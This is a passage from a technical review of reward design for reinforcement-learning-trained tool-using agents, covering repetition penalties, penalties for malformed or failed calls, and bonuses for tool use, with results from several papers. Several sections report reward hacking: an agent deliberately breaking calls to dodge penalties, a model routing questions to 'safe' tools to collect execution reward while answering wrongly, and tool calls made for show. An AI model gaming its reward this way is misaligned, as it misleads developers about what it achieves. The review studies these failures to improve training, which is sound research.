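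For the same reason, reducing the repetition penalty's weight might not be enough. When Huang and colleagues reduced the weight of their length reward from 1 to 0.5, average accuracy over the three benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 59.6%, and at a weight of 0.1 it was 59.0%. They suspect that GRPO's normalization partly cancelled the change in weight. A lower weight would at least prevent the repetition penalty from ranking wrong answers above correct ones, but the penalty could still determine which of two correct answers training favours.

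The two experiments differ in penalty strength, length reward and which tokens were penalized, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. Yeo and colleagues had a length reward that encouraged long wrong answers, and their penalty counteracted it. Huang and colleagues already rewarded brevity, so their penalty further encouraged short answers. They also penalized the whole response for common three-token sequences, while Yeo and colleagues penalized only the tokens in much longer matches. Shen and colleagues use the same n-gram length and maximum weight as Huang and colleagues. Their model is larger and their task is different, but the drop in accuracy is a good reason to test that setting with and without the penalty.

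### Repetition that helps the agent

Agents often have good reasons to repeat a call, such as rerunning tests after fixing a bug or checking on a long job. The agent has edited a file or time has passed since the last call, so the result may be different. The threshold derived earlier gives the largest penalty at which a useful retry is still worthwhile, but a better detector would not count it as repetition.

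*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for command-line work on about 10,000 examples in which a stronger model takes over from a failed attempt and completes the task. One of its filters removes examples with pointless loops, defined as repeating unsuccessful commands without effective adjustment. Under this definition, rerunning the tests after an edit is not a loop, because the edit is an adjustment. Repeatedly checking the status of a job is not a loop either, provided that the status request itself succeeds.

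A simple program cannot reliably tell whether an adjustment was effective, so Xie and colleagues first flag suspicious examples with fixed rules, then have a language model read each one in context and decide whether to remove it. They use this procedure to select training examples, where a false alarm removes one good example out of thousands. In a reward, the same false alarm would teach the agent to avoid something useful. A reward would also require the judging model to review flagged rollouts throughout training, which takes more compute and gives the agent a chance to learn what that model overlooks.

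Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, found that a simple repetition detector can penalize useful tool calls. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Their training method favours correct rollouts with few tool errors, and they tried extending this preference to rollouts with few repeated n-grams. The change lowered the model's reasoning scores and had a bad effect on the length of its responses. In some of the rollouts that the detector had marked down, the agent had made two similar calls with different inputs to verify a result. Most of the code in such a pair is identical, so an n-gram detector counts the second call as repetition.

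This changed which correct rollouts the model learned from, without reducing any rollout's reward. But a reward penalty that used the same detector would discourage the same checks more directly. Shang and colleagues concluded that complicated rules for scoring intermediate behaviour tend to penalize useful habits, and they kept a reward based only on the final answer. They present the failed attempt as a lesson from their own project and don't claim that such methods can never work.

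Comparing whole calls would have avoided penalizing these checks, because their arguments differ. It would still penalize exact reruns, which are sometimes wasteful. In one rollout that Shang and colleagues print, the agent counts the valid colourings of a 3-by-3 grid by testing all 19,683 possibilities, and gets 24. It then plans to run the code again "to ensure it wasn't a one-time anomaly". The program is deterministic, so a second run would return 24 again. Counting the colourings by another method would be a better check. However, the rerun would take a fraction of a second, and a penalty strong enough to prevent it might also discourage the agent from checking its work at all.

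### Letting loops fail

An agent stuck in a loop usually runs out of tokens or turns before it answers. If the developer scores that rollout as a failure, the outcome reward already discourages looping without a loop detector.

Some training methods remove this signal. DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, has an option called overlong filtering, which discards rollouts that hit the length limit so that sound reasoning is not punished for running out of space. When Shang and colleagues tried it, the share of overlong rollouts rose. They report that many of these rollouts contained repetition, which training did not discourage because the rollouts received no negative feedback. They went back to counting cut-off rollouts as failures. After that, when the share jumped, it fell again within the following training steps. In the first stage of training, it rose above 10% several times and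 came down each time.

This approach never penalizes a repeated call in a rollout that reaches the right answer, but it gives no signal when every rollout in a group hits the length limit. In the first runs of Yeo and colleagues, accuracy collapsed even though an output that hit the limit earned nothing. Those runs began with a model that had learned to imitate very long reasoning. Shang and colleagues began with a model whose answers averaged about 1,000 tokens, well below their limit of 8,000, so most of its early rollouts had room to finish. The outcome reward can probably control loops only while enough rollouts still end in an answer.

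### Repetition caused by training collapse

Repetition can also be a sign that training is failing. *RAGEN* (2025) describes this in small models trained on multi-turn games, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and calls it the Echo Trap. Early in training, the agents reason in varied ways. Later they settle on a few stock phrases that happened to earn reward, and repeat them whatever the situation. The rewards within each group become nearly identical, then the weight updates suddenly grow and performance breaks down. The spread of rewards usually shrinks before the average reward falls, so a shrinking spread can serve as an early warning.

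GRPO's normalization helps explain the collapse. Once the rollouts are nearly alike, normalization magnifies differences that are mostly due to chance. The model then learns from this noise, which makes it less likely to return to varied reasoning.

A repetition penalty does little about the Echo Trap, because most detectors look for repetition within one rollout, while the Echo Trap also involves repetition across rollouts. If the agent writes the same stock sentence once in every rollout, no single rollout contains any repetition. If it writes the sentence in every turn, the detector finds it, but all the rollouts receive about the same penalty, so most of it cancels within the group.

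The remedies in *RAGEN* act on the training signal rather than counting repeated words. They include training mainly on tasks where the agent's attempts earn clearly different rewards, using a learned estimate of expected reward as the baseline, and changing the limits on how far each update can move the model.

The dialogue agents described earlier had a related problem. They got stuck on one tool call because their choices had lost most of their randomness. A penalty on repeated calls would at least target the right behaviour, but it works only if the agent does something else in some rollouts of each group. A developer can therefore check whether rollouts of the same task still differ before adding a penalty. If they hardly differ, the developer has to restore that variety first.

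## Penalties for malformed and failed tool calls

Unlike a repetition penalty, a failed-call penalty can apply to an agent's first attempt. Its effect depends on which failures it counts, because some are mistakes and others are how the agent gets information.

### The checks a call has to pass

One of the tools in *ToolSciVer* enlarges part of a scientific figure. To use it, the agent names the image and gives the corners of the crop on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The call then has to pass five checks:

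| Check | How the zoom call could fail |
|---|---|
| Tags | The agent never closes the call tag |
| Syntax | The arguments lack a bracket |
| Name and arguments | The agent names a tool that does not exist, or gives a coordinate of 1,200 |
| Execution | The tool cannot open the image |
| Useful result | The crop shows the wrong panel |

The first three checks catch malformed calls, and the fourth catches execution failures. If the crop shows the wrong panel, nothing reports an error because the tool has worked.

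ToolSciVer applies one penalty to all malformed turns, including turns that contain two calls, and another to execution failures. The same mistake can fall under either penalty, depending on what information the harness has. If an agent requests row 12 of an eight-row table, a harness with access to the table's length can reject the call as malformed. Otherwise the call fails when the tool runs.

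*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate credit for readable calls, valid names and arguments, execution, and the final answer. *IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to serve users who change their minds mid-conversation. It penalizes empty replies, leftover call tags and calls to unavailable tools. Its tools are simulated, and the reward has no term for execution errors. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to improve over repeated attempts at a game or a simulated household or shopping task. It penalizes invalid moves, such as placing a mark at (−1, −1) in tic-tac-toe. The harness can read that move, but the move fails the third check because the square does not exist.

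When the tool is a Python interpreter, the harness only has to find the block of code. The interpreter then detects both syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and runtime errors, such as a division by zero, and both count as execution failures. The penalties work this way in ToRL and in CoRT, the method that *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses to train small models on mathematics. The error message normally names the type of error, so a developer could treat the two cases differently, but neither method's reward distinguishes them.

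None of these penalties covers the fifth check. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows why that check matters. Its agent consults several chest X-ray classifiers, which run without error but can give wrong diagnoses, often for different patients from one another. The agent earns an extra 0.1 if it is right when most of the tools it consulted are wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when most of them are right. Failed calls carry no deduction of their own, but the agent earns nothing for its diagnosis unless at least one tool has returned a valid response.

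### Syntax errors and failed experiments

An agent learns nothing about its task from a syntax error. A correctly written version of the same call would have been at least as useful, so penalizing malformed calls does not make a worse policy optimal.

A model that is still learning may respond differently. If it breaks a fifth of its calls and cannot yet write them more reliably, it can reduce the penalty only by calling tools less often or making simpler calls. To send a ten-line program as a JSON string, for example, the model must escape every inner quotation mark and line break, while a one-line sum offers few chances for error. Constrained decoding avoids much of this problem by preventing invalid syntax. Leaving broken calls out of training is riskier, because Cursor's agent learned to break calls deliberately to avoid negative rewards.

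An execution error can give the agent the information it needs. Suppose an agent suspects that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 99. It writes a loop that asserts this for each n, and Python stops with an error at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. The error shows the agent that its guess is wrong, but ToRL's penalty would still deduct 0.5 from the rollout's reward. ToRL would not penalize the same test if the program printed the counterexample instead.

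Other execution failures come from the harness. Many harnesses run each block of code separately, so a variable that the agent defined in one block no longer exists in the next. CoRT (Li et al.) keeps the session open between blocks, as a Jupyter notebook does, which removes this source of errors. Penalizing these errors would instead have taught the model to work around the lost variables, perhaps by putting all its code into one long program.

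### Penalty sizes compared

The size of a penalty is hard to judge without knowing the rewards for success and failure, so the last column of the table gives each penalty as a share of the difference between those rewards.

| Method | What costs the agent reward | Deduction | Success / failure | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | Any code that does not run | 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 25% |
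| CoRT | Every code attempt fails | 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 10% |
| MAGE | An invalid action | 0.5 | 10 / −10 | 2.5% |
| ToolSciVer | First malformed turn | 0.02 | 1 / 0 | 2% |
| ToolSciVer | First execution failure | 0.03 | 1 / 0 | 3% |
| IACM-RL, single replies | A malformed reply | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 30% to 50% |
| IACM-RL, whole dialogues | Each call to an unavailable tool | 1.0 | Total limited to between −4 and 8 | 8% of the range |
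| TIER | A call fails when it runs | 0.1 | 1 / 0.5 | 20% |

ToRL and MAGE both deduct 0.5, but ToRL's penalty is ten times as large relative to the outcome. TIER's 0.5 is the score it gives when all calls run but the answer is wrong. These shares apply when a group contains both successes and failures. When all outcomes in a group are the same, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which can make even ToolSciVer's 0.02 decisive.

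A penalty's effect depends as much on what triggers it as on its size. An agent might write two programs that crash, then correct the code and reach the right answer. ToRL's rule would lower its reward from 1 to 0.5, CoRT would deduct nothing because the third attempt worked, and ToolSciVer's failure penalty would deduct 0.045. This cannot happen in TIER, because the model writes the whole sequence of calls before any of them runs.

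The penalties in IACM-RL can also interact in unintended ways. If an agent makes four different calls to unavailable tools, it loses 4.0 for the calls and 0.5 for its low hit rate, and gains 0.9 for making varied calls, for a total of −3.6. But if it makes the same call twice in a row, a rule against loops replaces the whole score with −2.0. Repeating the last call would therefore raise its reward by 1.6. Under the same rule, a single immediate retry would reduce the score of an otherwise perfect dialogue to −2.0.

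The published results do not show what the penalties in IACM-RL and MAGE contribute. Zhu and colleagues began with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from example dialogues. Before reinforcement learning, about 0.6% of its calls were repeats or calls to unavailable tools, so the penalties had little left to correct. The IACM-RL ablations removed other parts of the training but kept the reward fixed. Yang and colleagues tested different ways of rewarding progress between attempts but did not test the penalty for invalid actions.

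### Two tests on mathematics with Python

ToRL and CoRT provide more direct evidence. Each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python, both with and without a penalty for failing code.

The main ToRL runs rewarded only correct answers. Adding the 0.5 penalty when training the smaller of the two models did not improve its accuracy. Allowing two tool calls per problem instead of one raised average accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty led the model to write overly simple code, which rarely crashes but cannot solve harder problems. The accuracy curves alone cannot confirm this explanation.

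The penalty may also have added little. In the runs without it, the share of responses that contained code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps, and the share of code that ran without errors rose too. Correct responses contained working code more often than incorrect ones, so the outcome reward already favoured code that ran. ToRL's default limit of one call per problem strengthens this effect, because an agent whose program crashes cannot run another.

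In CoRT, Li and colleagues penalized a rollout only if all its code failed, to prevent endless series of failing attempts. They tested the penalty on two models that had already learned to use Python from examples. For the first model, the examples began with a hint to use code. For the second, the hints came at the points where the reasoning turned to tedious calculation by hand or to needless checking of Python's results. The table gives the accuracy on AIME 2024:

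| Starting model | Without the penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One hint at the start | 37.9% | 43.1% |
| Hints where needed | 38.3% | 41.0% |

A penalty of 0.5 made performance worse. Li and colleagues think that it discouraged the model from experimenting with code.

Both models improved, but the gains are small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 5.2 percentage points is about one and a half problems and 2.7 points is less than one. Li and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise but does not make the 30 problems more representative. They also compared the highest accuracy each run reached, which can be partly due to luck.

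Suppose an ambitious program crashes 30% of the time and a simple one 10%. Under ToRL's rule with one call, the ambitious program loses an extra 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in reward on average. The rewards for success and failure differ by 2, so the ambitious program earns a higher average reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

Suppose the agent gets three attempts under CoRT's rule, and each fails or succeeds independently. All three ambitious programs crash 2.7% of the time, and all three simple ones 0.1%. With a penalty of 0.1, ambitious code is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.26 points to the success rate. But a model may misuse a library in the same way every time. If all three attempts always fail or succeed together, the threshold rises to 2 points, or to 10 points if the penalty is 0.5. Such repeated failures would fit the drop in performance at a penalty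 of 0.5, although Li and colleagues' experiment does not test this explanation.

The two results are therefore compatible. CoRT used a lighter penalty that a later success could cancel, and its models had already been trained to use Python, while ToRL's model had not. Any of these differences could explain why only CoRT improved.

### Credit for each stage

Kulkarni and colleagues reward each successful stage instead of deducting points for failures. TIER's maximum is 10 points, which they scale to a reward between 0 and 1:

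- 1 point if the harness can read the calls. If it cannot, the total is 0.
- Up to 3 points for valid tool names, parameters and data types. Each mismatched parameter or type costs a quarter of a point, and one invalid tool name forfeits all 3.
- 1 point if every call runs without error.
- 5 points for the correct answer.

If a sequence of calls has one argument of the wrong type and fails when it runs, it earns 1 + 2.75 = 3.75 points, or 0.375 after scaling. If every call runs but the answer is wrong, the score is 0.5. The execution point is all or nothing because later calls often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent may have to look up a flight's destination before it can check the weather there. Kulkarni and colleagues gave the answer half the points because, with less weight on it, the model learned to produce valid calls without solving the task.

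They trained Qwen3-8B with different parts of this reward and tested it on 766 questions that needed up to six calls to tools it had not seen in training.

| Reward in training | All questions | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable calls and answer | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus execution | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| The same, plus names and arguments, without execution | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
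| All four parts | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Adding only the execution reward lowered overall accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues read the model's rollouts every 100 training steps and found that the model was sending most questions to a few "safe" tools that rarely failed, which earned it the execution reward even when its answers were wrong. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that rewarding error-free calls can discourage an agent from using the tools it needs. The execution reward did, though, raise accuracy on two-call questions from 1.3% to 12.6%.

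When the reward also covered tool names and arguments, adding execution raised accuracy from 71.3% to 98.6%. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that checking names and arguments helps the model distinguish between tools. This explanation seems incomplete, because a correct call to a safe, irrelevant tool also passes those checks. Partial credit for nearly correct arguments may have taught the model to use the harder tools properly, which would have removed the advantage of the safe ones.

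The comparison has two limits. First, whenever Kulkarni and colleagues removed a part of the reward, they redistributed its weight among the others, so the runs also differ in how the remaining parts are weighted. Second, the model wrote all its calls in one turn, so it could not use a failed call to improve later ones in the same rollout. A reward that works well in that setting may be too strict for an agent that learns from its errors as it goes.

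### Graded penalties and smoother training

ToolSciVer deducts different amounts for different kinds of failure. The first malformed turn adds 0.20 to a penalty score, and each further one adds 0.10. The first execution failure adds 0.30, and each further one adds 0.15. A rollout that has a tool error and ends without a valid answer gets another 0.40. The score cannot exceed 1.5, and the reward falls by a tenth of the score. An agent with two malformed turns and one execution failure loses 0.06 of reward if it gives a valid answer and 0.10 if it does not.

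Execution failures therefore receive a larger penalty than malformed turns, the reverse of what follows from the argument about experiments. This order is easier to defend for these tools than for Python, because they read tables, parse charts and enlarge images, and their error messages seldom reveal anything about the scientific claim the agent is checking.

ToolSciVer may penalize failures more heavily through another part of its reward. It multiplies the reward for the answer and its format, at most 1.1 together, by a coefficient that falls when a rollout makes more calls than the correct rollout with the fewest calls in its group. If one call is enough and an agent makes two, the coefficient is sin(2π/3), or about 0.87, which takes about 0.15 off the maximum of 1.1. If failed calls count towards the total, an agent that retries after one failure loses about five times as much for the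 extra call as for the failure itself.

This graded penalty gave smoother training curves than a coarser one, but the comparison did not cover final accuracy. Some of the smoothness is expected from the formula, because a score that rises in small steps varies less abruptly than a coarse penalty even if the agent behaves the same way.

The finished agent's results suggest that making fewer malformed or failed calls explains only part of its gains. The table compares the agent with the untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, when both have the same tools. The accuracy columns show the change, in percentage points, from the untrained model's accuracy without tools.

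| Type of figure | Successful calls, untrained | Successful calls, trained | Accuracy change, untrained | Accuracy change, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 88.3% | 97.4% | +3.3 | +16.2 |
| Charts | 93.5% | 96.5% | +0.8 | +11.5 |
| Figures with several panels | 48.9% | 50.8% | −1.0 | +7.2 |

On figures with several panels, about half of the tool calls still failed after training, but accuracy rose by about 8 points. Training also improved the agent's reasoning. In a separate test, both models received the relevant evidence in words and had no tools. The trained model was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the other.

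### Cleaner calls or fewer experiments

An agent penalized for failed calls can lower its error rate by writing the same calls more carefully or by avoiding calls that are likely to fail. Suppose half of an agent's programs are simple and crash 10% of the time, and the other half are complex and crash 30% of the time. Its overall error rate is 20%. If it stops writing complex programs, the rate falls to 10%, even though it has not become better at programming.

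Accuracy does not distinguish the two effects either. ToRL's accuracy did not change, which could mean that the effects of more careful code and less ambitious code cancelled out, or that the penalty changed very little. In CoRT, more careful code may have mattered more than lost experimentation at a penalty weight of 0.1, and less at 0.5. The 0.1 penalty may instead have mainly stopped long runs of failing code, as Li and colleagues intended. The CodeDance results described earlier also fit either explanation, since coding errors fell sharply but accuracy hardly rose.

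TIER comes closest to separating more careful tool use from reduced experimentation, because Kulkarni and colleagues looked at which tools the model chose. A similar check for Python would compare programs written for the same problems by models trained with and without the penalty. The penalty has made coding more careful if the penalized model attempts the same searches and simulations with fewer crashes, but it has reduced experimentation if the model replaces them with short calculations. A developer could also train one model with a penalty only for syntax errors and another with a penalty only for runtime errors. If lost experimentation is the problem, the second model should show most of the harm.

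Such a comparison needs a run with no penalty. In ToRL, the model's code became more reliable when the reward depended only on the answer, so the error rate in a penalized run might have fallen without the penalty.

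## Penalties for not using tools

An agent may stop calling tools if failed calls reduce its reward or if its reward depends only on the outcome of its task. Many developers therefore penalize agents for not using tools or give them a bonus for calling one.

### How tool use disappears

Models often misuse unfamiliar tools. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The model's early programs failed because they left out an import, used undefined variables, had the wrong indentation or never printed the result. Without a reward for calling the tool, the number of calls dropped quickly and the model went back to reasoning in plain text.

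This can happen even if the tool would eventually help. Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly without a tool and 75% with a working call. At first, half of its calls are broken, and after a broken call it answers only 20% correctly. Calling the tool then succeeds in 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 47.5% of rollouts, so the outcome reward favours answering directly. If the agent learned to write 95% of its calls correctly, its success rate with the tool would rise to about 72%, and the same reward would favour calling it. An agent that stops calling the tool early never gets that far. With rewards of 1 and 0, a bonus above 0.225 for calling the tool would keep the agent using it at first, and the bonus would no longer be needed once the agent had learned the syntax.

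The outcome reward can also increase tool use, as it did in the ToRL runs described earlier. Whether tool use rises or falls depends on whether the model's early calls help on average.

An agent can stop using a reliable tool if its direct answers are usually right. When every rollout in a group is correct, those with and without a tool call get the same advantage, so training on that group doesn't favour calling the tool. A small drawback, such as sometimes reaching the length limit before answering, can then be enough to make the agent stop calling it.

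Tool calls are hard to bring back once they become rare. If 1% of rollouts contain a call, about 92% of groups of eight contain none, so they give no comparison between calling the tool and not calling it. A no-tool penalty does not help in those groups, because it lowers all eight rewards by the same amount and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The penalty therefore has to take effect while the agent still calls the tool occasionally.

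### Tool use in ParaVT

The video agent ParaVT had both problems. It made broken calls, and it could answer some questions without a close-up. Yang and colleagues first trained it on examples, 30% of which used tools, and it averaged 2.5 calls per rollout before the collapse under plain GRPO described earlier. When they added a no-tool penalty, the agent kept calling tools, but its format score stayed low because the penalty encouraged calls without teaching the syntax. They do not report the penalty's size or the resulting agent's accuracy.

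The final recipe has three parts. The first covers format. The harness writes the opening reasoning tag, and the agent gains reward for closing its tags and loses some for leaving its reasoning open. The second is a separate bonus for well-formed tool calls. The third changes the task instead of the reward. For each question, the agent sees 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 overview frames, with the number chosen at random and kept the same for all eight rollouts in the group. With four frames, the agent often needs a close-up to find the answer, so rollouts with tool calls can outscore those without. With 64, it can often answer directly and loses no reward for doing so.

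The table gives average calls and format scores over each training run, then test accuracy. VideoMME and LongVideoBench are sets of questions about long videos, and the last column averages the scores on these two tests and four others.

| Training | Calls per rollout | Format score | VideoMME | LongVideoBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.50 | 0.13 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 59.7 |
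| Plain GRPO | 0.02 | 0.13 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| GRPO with the format part | 0.19 | 0.35 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with varied frames | 1.36 | 0.10 | 61.3 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Full recipe | 0.21 | 0.41 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Full recipe without the tool bonus | 0.04 | 0.33 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 59.7 |

Removing the tool bonus cut tool calls from 0.21 to 0.04 per rollout and lowered accuracy on LongVideoBench by 3.2 percentage points, to about the level of plain GRPO. The other five scores fell by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These smaller drops could be noise, since scores on two of the tests moved by about 2 points between checkpoints when Yang and colleagues trained the full recipe for longer. The bonus probably helped on LongVideoBench, but there is little evidence that it helped elsewhere.

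Making more calls did not by itself improve accuracy. With varied frames alone, the agent made more than six times as many calls as with the full recipe, but its average score and format score were the lowest in the table.

Plain GRPO scored 62.0% on VideoMME, against 62.1% for the full recipe, although its agent had almost stopped calling tools during training. This suggests that skipping the tool is not always a mistake, but the agent may have called it more often in testing. The full-recipe agent averaged only 0.21 calls per rollout in training, when it sampled tokens at random. In testing, when it always chose its most probable token, it called the tool on at least 99.6% of the questions in every test. Yang and colleagues report test-time tool use only for the full-recipe agent.

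In two other experiments, the agent never called the tool during reinforcement learning, so a bonus or penalty would have had no calls to reinforce. One used an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, which made no calls in 520 steps although its format stayed nearly perfect. The other used the usual model after training it on additional examples of parallel tool calls, which raised its initial accuracy on VideoMME from 61.3% to 62.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model may have become good enough to answer without the tool.

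### Four reward rules compared

Rules that reward tool use differ in which tasks they affect most. The table assumes a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure, and 0.1 for every bonus or deduction. Each entry is the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at which calling the tool still earns at least as much expected reward as answering directly.

| Rule | Right 90% of the time without the tool | Right 50% of the time | Right 20% of the time |
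|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.1 if there is no call | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add 0.1 per call (agent makes three) | 30 | 30 | 20 (all of it) |
| Add 0.1 if there is a call and the answer is correct | 8.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Deduct 0.1 if there is no call and the answer is wrong | 1 | 5 | 8 |

A flat no-tool penalty encourages tool use equally on every task. A bonus per call grows with the number of calls, so it needs a cap. A bonus given only for correct answers encourages tool use most on tasks that the agent can already do without the tool, because it receives the bonus most often on those tasks. The last rule instead encourages tool use most on tasks where the agent usually fails without the tool. RetroAgent, the molecule-planning agent described earlier, uses this rule.

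Group normalisation widens the difference between the last two rules. When all eight rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus for correct answers with a call, so GRPO amplifies it and trains the agent to call a tool on an easy question. The deduction for wrong answers without a call has no effect in that group, but it provides the whole signal when all eight rollouts are wrong. It therefore encourages calls mainly on questions where direct answers fail, although an agent can also avoid the deduction with a dummy call.

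### A bonus that fades

Qin and colleagues used a bonus per call to keep their mathematics agent from abandoning Python. Their method, called SPEAR, gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for correct formatting, and adds:

μ · min(1, 0.1n)

Here n is the number of turns with a valid tool call. The weight μ starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to 0 at step 200.

Because the bonus is capped at 1, a correct answer without any calls always scores higher than a wrong answer with ten. As with the caps discussed earlier, the bonus can still change the best policy. The rewards for success and failure differ by 2, so at the start of training ten calls add as much to the average reward as a 50-percentage-point increase in the success rate. An agent that makes ten calls and succeeds 40% of the time averages −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, while one that answers directly and succeeds 80% of the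 time averages 0.6. In the mathematics runs with the shorter context, the agent had at most eight turns, too few to reach the cap.

Qin and colleagues also tried the bonus at a constant weight. The agent learned to use Python at first, but it made more and more calls until it ran out of context before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell. The fading weight limits this problem. The bonus can offset at most 25 points of success rate by step 100, about 7 points by step 150, and nothing from step 200. These sizes carry over to training more or less directly, because Qin and colleagues do not divide by the group's standard deviation.

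The full method also replays the agent's own earlier successes. Adding the fading bonus to this replay improved accuracy by 0.5 to 5 percentage points in all eight comparisons, which covered two models and two context lengths on the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and 2025.

Results were less consistent on household and shopping tasks, where scores rose in six of eight comparisons and fell in two, by 5.4 and 3.7 points. Qin and colleagues suggest that the task and the training algorithm may explain the exceptions. Another possible reason is that the agent can act in these environments only through tool calls. It doesn't need a reward to start using them, so the bonus mostly favours longer rollouts.

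Agents can also keep calling tools often after the bonus for doing so ends. Qin and colleagues trained search agents for 300 steps and ended the bonus at step 200, but the finished agents still made more than 14 calls per question. They describe this as the expected result of encouraging exploration early on. The SPEAR agent with 7 billion parameters scored higher than Search-R1, an earlier search agent, on all four sets of questions that require combining several facts. It scored 3.6 and 5.2 points lower on two of the three sets of single-fact questions. The two agents differ in other ways, so the bonus may not be the cause, but repeated searching is more likely to help with questions that require several facts.

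### How the effect depends on the starting model

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* gives a more controlled comparison of training with and without a tool bonus. Its two agents answer questions about detailed images and can crop and enlarge any region. One, Qwen2.5-VL, had no specific training with this tool, while the other, Qwen3-VL, had already learned to use it. At each of 21 checkpoints, the researchers tested the same agent with and without the tool, so they could count the calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one and those that did the reverse.

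The main runs rewarded only correct answers:

| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Calls that rescue a question otherwise wrong | 10% | 13% | 41% | 37% |
| Calls that spoil a question otherwise right | 40% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

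Most of the improvement came from better unaided answers. Qwen2.5-VL was less accurate with the tool than without it at first and slightly more accurate with it by the end, mainly because using the tool hurt its accuracy less. Qwen3-VL benefited from the tool throughout, but the benefit shrank from about 8 percentage points to 5 because its unaided accuracy rose faster than its accuracy with the tool. A no-tool penalty set to match the initial benefit would have been too large by the end.

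The researchers then repeated the training without the tool, and again with the bonus of 0.1 mentioned earlier. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL almost never called it in testing, so calls corrected few wrong answers and spoiled few right ones. With the bonus, it called the tool much more often than after outcome-only training, both on questions it could not answer unaided and on those it could. The share of calls that corrected a wrong answer rose only modestly, so the extra gains and errors came mainly from calling more often.

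Qwen3-VL behaved much the same under all three conditions. It could already use the tool and kept using it without a bonus. A bonus can therefore change how often a model new to a tool calls it, but here it had little effect on a model that already used the tool.

Qwen2.5-VL still called the tool too rarely. On three of the six tests, the researchers looked at questions that it got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained agent still got 370 of these wrong, and it had not called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers inspected 100 of the 271 and judged that the agent should have called the tool in 82. Of the 99 failures with a call, which they also inspected, the agent had cropped the wrong region in 52. In another 37, the crop showed the evidence but the agent still answered incorrectly.

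More calls would therefore have helped on only some questions. If Qwen2.5-VL had called the tool on every question and the final rates in the table had held, the calls would have corrected a wrong answer on about 4.8% of questions and made a correct answer wrong on about 2.8%. The real gain could be larger or smaller, because these rates come from questions on which the agent chose to call the tool.

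### Calls made for show

An agent can also call a tool and ignore the result. Ma, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking and study it in agents that answer questions by searching. They define it by a causal test, which a call fails if the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same when someone changes the retrieved text in a way that matters.

The agents that Ma and colleagues describe received no explicit bonus for each call. They were rewarded only for the format, including well-formed calls, and for the answer. A flat penalty for not using tools would add a further incentive to make empty calls. Ma and colleagues argue that search is especially prone to this problem because a failed program produces a visible error, while nothing reveals that an agent has ignored a search result.

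As evidence, Ma and colleagues report that an agent with four search tools relied on a narrower selection of them as training went on, though this would also happen if the agent had simply found the best tool. Their test with biomedical questions is stronger evidence. When they added an irrelevant tool, the accuracy of an agent trained with ordinary rewards fell from 38.9% to 31.8% on one set of questions and from 42.1% to 37.6% on another. An agent that judged each tool by what it returned should have been less affected.

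Their alternative is to reward the agent for using evidence instead of for making the call. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the results were helpful and cite the useful passages by number. Valid citations earn 1 and invalid ones −1, averaged over the rollout. The training program also swaps cited passages for unrelated text and measures how much the agent's probability of declaring the results helpful falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. A third term scores the answer, mostly on whether the cited passages support it early in training and mostly on whether it is correct later. The total reward is the average of the three terms.

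On all seven general question sets, this agent scored 4 to 11 percentage points higher than one with the same tools and ordinary rewards. With the irrelevant biomedical tool, its accuracy fell by less than 2 points on both sets. Its training had also begun with demonstrations from GPT-5, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference, although the demonstrations alone produced a much weaker agent.

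The formula also contains a large hidden penalty for not using tools. An agent that answers correctly without searching earns nothing for citations or for the swapping test, so its total is at most 1/3. A wrong answer after one search, with a valid citation and a score of 0.6 on the swapping test, earns at least (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.53, which is more than the correct answer earns. The penalty may be acceptable in a research assistant whose users want a source for every statement, since the evidence is then part of the task, but it would be a serious distortion in an agent that should answer simple questions directly.

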